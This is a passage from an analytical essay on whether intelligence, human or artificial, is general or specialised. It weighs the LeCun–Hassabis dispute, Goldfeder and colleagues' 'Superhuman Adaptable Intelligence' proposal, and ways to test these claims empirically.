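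GPT-5's overall working memory score of 40% is a poor guide to how it would do on a particular memory task. Its perfect score with text did not extend to remembering sounds. Some of these gaps may only reflect which kinds of input its developers had worked on, and one model's scores can't show which of its abilities belong together.

Burnell and colleagues can partly answer this objection because they drew on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as differences between people's test scores. If an injury can destroy one ability and leave another intact, the two are at least partly separate, even if healthy people who are good at one are usually good at the other. Together, these sources give better evidence about how the human mind works than test scores alone, but they all concern humans.

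The two lists of ten also differ. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed, while Burnell and colleagues leave it out because it depends partly on hardware. Burnell and colleagues list metacognition, attention and social cognition as separate faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues do not, and they treat understanding other minds as part of reasoning. The lists should have been more alike if human psychology supplied one obvious way to divide up a mind. Burnell also led the 2023 study that found three factors in the scores of 29 language models. The models weren't tested on all ten faculties, so the result doesn't refute the new list, but it doesn't support a division into ten either.

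Burnell and colleagues concede much of this. They think it possible, "even likely", that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to AI, and they expect to find processes in AI systems that people do not have. They also note that the usual distinction between short-term and long-term memory describes mechanisms in the human brain, and they would rather measure how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, give working memory, long-term storage and retrieval ten points each, so nearly a third of their total depends on a division that may not suit machines.

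Researchers could find out which categories suit machines by testing many systems on many tasks. If memory is a useful category for AI, a system's scores on some memory tasks should predict its scores on other memory tasks better than its scores on reasoning or perception tasks do. If they don't, a different grouping might predict performance better, even if it has no name in human psychology.

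## Whether human intelligence is itself general

Comparing AI systems with people is an odd way to measure generality if people aren't general themselves. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He said that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that humans are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the exchange.

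### General and universal intelligence

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment. He accepted that no real mind has that ability, because any finite system must specialise to some extent under the no-free-lunch theorems. He used "general" to describe a system that could in theory learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. He said human brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory that can run any program.

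In *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum discussion of LeCun's views, one commenter similarly says that people can learn "anything not everything". Someone could become a surgeon, a concert pianist or a patent lawyer, but nobody has time to master every profession. To refute this, LeCun would have to show that there are tasks no human could learn.

Hassabis's definition assumes unlimited time and memory, which real minds don't have. With enough paper, a person could follow a chess program's instructions by hand. But if the program takes a billion steps to choose a move and the person takes a second over each step, every move will take about 32 years. People can therefore play chess as well as any computer in theory, but they wouldn't live long enough to finish a game. Someone who can run any program also can't necessarily learn any task, because a learner has to find the right program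 first.

Hassabis had better evidence in what people have done. LeCun said that humans "suck" at chess because they can't remember enough possible sequences of moves. Hassabis found it more remarkable that humans had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. A working airliner is better evidence than chess that humans can solve problems very unlike those of their ancestors, because people designed chess for people to play, while aerodynamics wasn't designed to suit the human mind. But an airliner, like a submarine, is the work of a whole society, not a single brain.

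### Evolution, chess and echolocation

Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues set out a longer argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They accept the distinction between general and universal intelligence but think that humans have neither.

Goldfeder and colleagues begin with evolution, which equipped humans with the skills they needed to survive. These skills feel easy to us even when they are complicated. Walking has been hard to build into machines and chess comparatively easy, whereas people find walking easy and chess hard, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. The paradox is good evidence that people misjudge how difficult tasks are, but it doesn't show that people can do only a narrow range of them. Goldfeder and colleagues say that humans are incredibly good at adapting, but only within the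 range of tasks they evolved to deal with. Humans didn't evolve specifically to do calculus or write software, yet people learn to do both. Either the range is broad enough to include such tasks, or people often learn things outside it.

Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that people do such things badly. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. LeCun likewise says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that if humans had general intelligence, a $30 gadget couldn't beat them at chess.

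Losing to a specialist shows a limit on capability, not on generality. Imagine 100 tasks and 100 machines, each scoring 1 on its own task and 0 on the rest. A person who scores 0.6 on every task would lose all 100 contests, but would be the only competitor able to do more than one task. The chess example counts against human generality only if being able to play chess means playing about as well as the best machines. By that standard, humans became less general as chess programs improved, even though human abilities had not changed.

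Echolocation is a better example for Goldfeder and colleagues, because bats and dolphins do it superbly and most people can't do it. A few blind people learn to detect obstacles by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, but none of them could catch a moth that way, as bats do. Human abilities clearly have gaps, but judging whether the gaps outweigh the abilities would require counting tasks, and there is no natural way to decide what counts as one task.

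### A tiny fraction of all possible problems

According to Goldfeder and colleagues, people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling. But people have discovered many of their blind spots, including ultraviolet light and four-dimensional puzzles, so the gaps are less hidden than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest.

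Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that humans, with their finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but it is true of every other mind as well. Consider rules that give a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and each rule can answer yes or no to each of them. A mind with B bits of memory can hold at most 2ᴮ different rules, so the share of all the rules that it could ever learn is at most

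$$\frac{2^{B}}{2^{2^{100}}}=2^{\,B-2^{100}}$$

Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise about 10³⁰ answers. If a brain could store 10¹⁵ bits, the share of rules it could learn would be so close to zero that a thousand times more memory would make no practical difference. The argument therefore applies equally to humans, octopuses and computers, and cannot show that humans are more specialised than anything else.

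Yudkowsky had answered an argument of this kind years earlier, using the example of a hash function, which turns any string of characters into a code. The code is easy to calculate, but if the function is secure, guessing is the only way to recover the string. If the string is 256 random bits, a computer making a trillion trillion guesses a second would need more than 10⁴⁵ years to try every possibility. A tiny program that stores the string can answer at once. It would beat any physically possible superintelligence at this task, unless the superintelligence could look inside the program or trick someone into revealing the answer.

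Yudkowsky concludes that no mind is perfectly general. But one mind can still be more general than another, so he considers it a fallacy to infer that there is nothing remarkable about humans being able to learn many more kinds of thing than chimpanzees can.

Only an agent that already has the answer can solve the hash problem, so it doesn't measure the ability to work things out. An examiner can leave it out of a test for that reason, regardless of human weakness, and the same goes for rules without patterns. But the reason doesn't apply to echolocation, which bats use to find their way through unfamiliar places, so the examiner can't dismiss everything that humans fail at as contrived.

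### Whether breadth costs depth

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that limited resources favour specialists. An agent that divides a fixed amount of energy among more tasks has less for each. They cite research in ecology suggesting that an organism suited to many environments never has the ideal traits for any one of them. They think different AI systems should handle protein folding and household tasks such as folding laundry.

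The energy argument assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 10 units of effort to learn alone, but 8 of those units go toward learning something all ten require. Ten specialists would need 100 units in total, while one generalist would need 8 + (10 × 2) = 28. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. It can also do harm when tasks compete for the same parts of a model.

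Only evidence can settle which effect is stronger. If skills mostly competed, language models of the same size that were better at some tests would tend to be worse at others. But in Kearns's data, scores on different tests still tended to rise together after he removed the effect of size. All the tests were written, however, so they don't show whether the same is true of physical tasks such as doing laundry.

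In sport, both effects seem to matter, at different levels. In the comments on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, one commenter points out that a very unfit person will do badly at almost any sport, and another replies that Olympic athletes in different sports have very different builds. Perhaps mental skills also support each other at ordinary levels and trade off against each other near the top. In that case specialists would win most contests, as Goldfeder and colleagues expect, but people could still be competent at a great many things.

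Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some broad AI models send each query to a specialised part of the network. Such a model can still be general, because generality is about what the whole agent can do. Their argument also makes their view hard to refute, because if one system predicted protein structures and folded laundry better than any specialist, they could say that it had specialised internally.

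Armstrong raised a related doubt in his post. Researchers had hoped for general intelligence since the 1950s but had succeeded mainly at narrow tasks such as chess, quiz shows and driving. He wondered whether it might be very hard to build a mind that performs well in many fields. To illustrate this, he imagined minds with three abilities, each scored from 0 to 100, and defined a mind's power as the product of the three scores.

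| | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced mind | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Mind with two strengths | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Social specialist | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Social and spatial specialists, badly combined | 21 | 21 | 5 | 2,205 |

If the first three minds took equal effort to build, the specialist would be the most powerful, even though multiplying the scores penalises any weakness and so ought to favour balanced minds. Combining two specialists might not help, because their abilities could interfere with each other, as in the last row.

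Armstrong chose these numbers to illustrate a possibility, and he remained convinced that general intelligence was possible. If the two specialists combined perfectly, their power would be 100 × 100 × 5 = 50,000, so the result depends almost entirely on how well abilities combine. The historical evidence has also changed since 2014, because by late 2026 the same language models could write software, do advanced mathematics and work out the rules of unfamiliar games.

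Armstrong also argued that people are far from general because they would be very bad at predicting what a randomly chosen, complicated Turing machine would do. Another forum user, Wei Dai, replied that nothing with limited computing power could do this. Dai added that humans had specialised in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, before evolution produced minds specialised for them. Armstrong thought evolution was a poor guide to what engineers could build. He suggested that a little understanding and planning can achieve a lot when each generation can build on the work of the last.

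A third commenter suspected that the closest thing to a general intelligence might be a "skill acquisition module", which could produce specialised skills as needed without being good at everything itself. This would make LeCun right that human skills are specialised and Hassabis right that the process behind them is broad. But the commenter thought the process probably worked well only for subjects that people could relate to ways of thinking they already had.

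### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues also think that acquiring skills matters more than having them. They want AI researchers to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead of AGI. They define this as AI "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" that can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human abilities. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills.

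They want a definition to be achievable, consistent and measurable, and think earlier definitions fail at least one of these criteria. They call Legg and Hutter's definition unachievable because no finite system could do well in so many environments. They call Hendrycks and colleagues' inconsistent because it treats human abilities as general. They consider OpenAI's unmeasurable because the list of tasks to test would never stop growing. Their own definition is closest to Chollet's, but they object to his calling human abilities "general" and to his human benchmark.

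Their approach has two advantages. A system loses no credit for skills it has not yet needed, and it can earn credit for skills that no human has. But to time a system's learning, an examiner has to decide what level of skill counts as having learned the task. Suppose one system reaches a modest level in an hour and never improves, while another takes a day and becomes far better. Either could count as the faster learner, depending on the level chosen. The definition sets that level only for human tasks, where the system must beat humans, so it still relies on human performance. It sets no level for other tasks, because there are no human scores to beat.

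The examiner also has to choose which tasks to time. "Any task humans can do" covers at least as many tasks as the list in OpenAI's definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider unmeasurable. By timing how quickly a system learns a few of them, the examiner can infer how it would do on the others only if the sample is representative.

Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks beyond human abilities only if they are important, or have "utility", to exclude an endless supply of useless tasks. They admit that they have not defined utility, mention economic value and the agreement of society as possibilities, and say that the choice makes little difference to their argument. But it could greatly affect the results. If one system learned to design proteins in a day and to interpret dolphin calls in a month, and another did the reverse, a drug company and a marine biologist would probably disagree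 about which was more adaptable.

Economic value and social agreement both depend on people, so humans would still decide which non-human abilities count. This is reasonable for a research goal, because people should have a say in which machines they build. But it seriously limits a measure meant for every kind of mind, since an ability can matter a great deal to a bat without being useful to people.

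### Whether humans can understand every other animal

In the 2023 forum post *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis takes nearly the opposite view from LeCun. Ruthenis thinks that generality is all or nothing and that humans have it. Ruthenis argues that people can think about any mathematical object because they can group details into larger units. A chess player can see a long series of moves as one strategy, and an economist can treat a mass of traders as a market. Some systems have too many parts to keep in mind at once, but Ruthenis sees this as a limit on how much people can handle, which pen and paper can ease, and not on what kinds of thing they can understand.

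A commenter asked what Ruthenis would expect to see if there were no such all-or-nothing property. Ruthenis answered that animals' mental abilities would vary more, and that octopuses, for instance, might often do things whose benefits people could never explain. Instead, people always seem able to work out why an animal's strategy succeeds.

This is a real prediction, and human success at explaining other animals is some evidence of breadth. But humans could understand every octopus and still not be able to understand everything, just as a good chess player can follow a beginner's plans but not a grandmaster's. People may also mistake a strategy they don't understand for instinct or luck. Edinger's followers dismissed much of what birds did as instinct without realising they were missing anything.

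Even successful explanations can take a long time. Biologists didn't confirm that bats navigate by echoes until around 1940, using equipment that could detect sounds too high for people to hear. And understanding how a bat hunts doesn't enable anyone to hunt like one. Ruthenis's argument is therefore about how many things people can eventually explain, which is only part of what they can do.

Ruthenis compares generality to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. The same commenter pointed out that very simple systems are Turing-complete, such as Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The commenter suggested that if the threshold for generality were equally low, some neural networks from about 1995 might already have passed it. A test that both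 humans and such networks pass would not help anyone compare them.

Ruthenis accepts that minds above the threshold can differ greatly in memory and processing power. These differences matter more for measurement than the threshold does. If a person would need a million years to understand something, it makes little practical difference whether the obstacle is one of quantity or kind.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

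LeCun and Hassabis disagree partly about words. LeCun told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. A commenter in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* pointed out that such machines would meet most people's definition of AGI, although LeCun says there is no such thing as AGI. Hassabis agrees that every finite mind has to specialise somewhat. Calling the human ability to learn "general" or "specialised" does not change what we should expect a person to learn.

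Those who think human intelligence is general and those who think it is specialised disagree about facts if they make different predictions about what people can learn. Researchers could test this by training volunteers for months on a series of tasks that become less and less like anything in human experience, such as predicting how objects move in four dimensions. People should soon stop improving on the stranger tasks if they can adapt only to the kinds of task they evolved for, but should keep improving, though perhaps slowly, if they can learn almost anything. The tasks should be ones that some animal or machine can already learn, so that a failure can't be blamed on a task being impossible.

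Whether learning many subjects reduces skill in each one is also a factual question. Experimenters could train two AI models of the same size for the same length of time, one on biology alone and the other on many subjects, and compare their skill at biology. They would have to repeat this with larger models, since breadth may reduce a small model's skill in each subject without reducing a large one's.

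LeCun and Hassabis also disagree about how close current AI systems are to human intelligence. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that LeCun suggested in May 2026 that current language models are not intelligent, because a system shows intelligence by solving new problems without prior training. Citing a paraphrase of Piaget, he called intelligence "what you do when you don't know". Four months later, GPT-6 got an almost perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, whose games require players to discover the rules for themselves. This is strong evidence against LeCun's claim, unless the model's training had included very similar games. Testing the model on problems much less like its training data would help to show whether such training explains its score.
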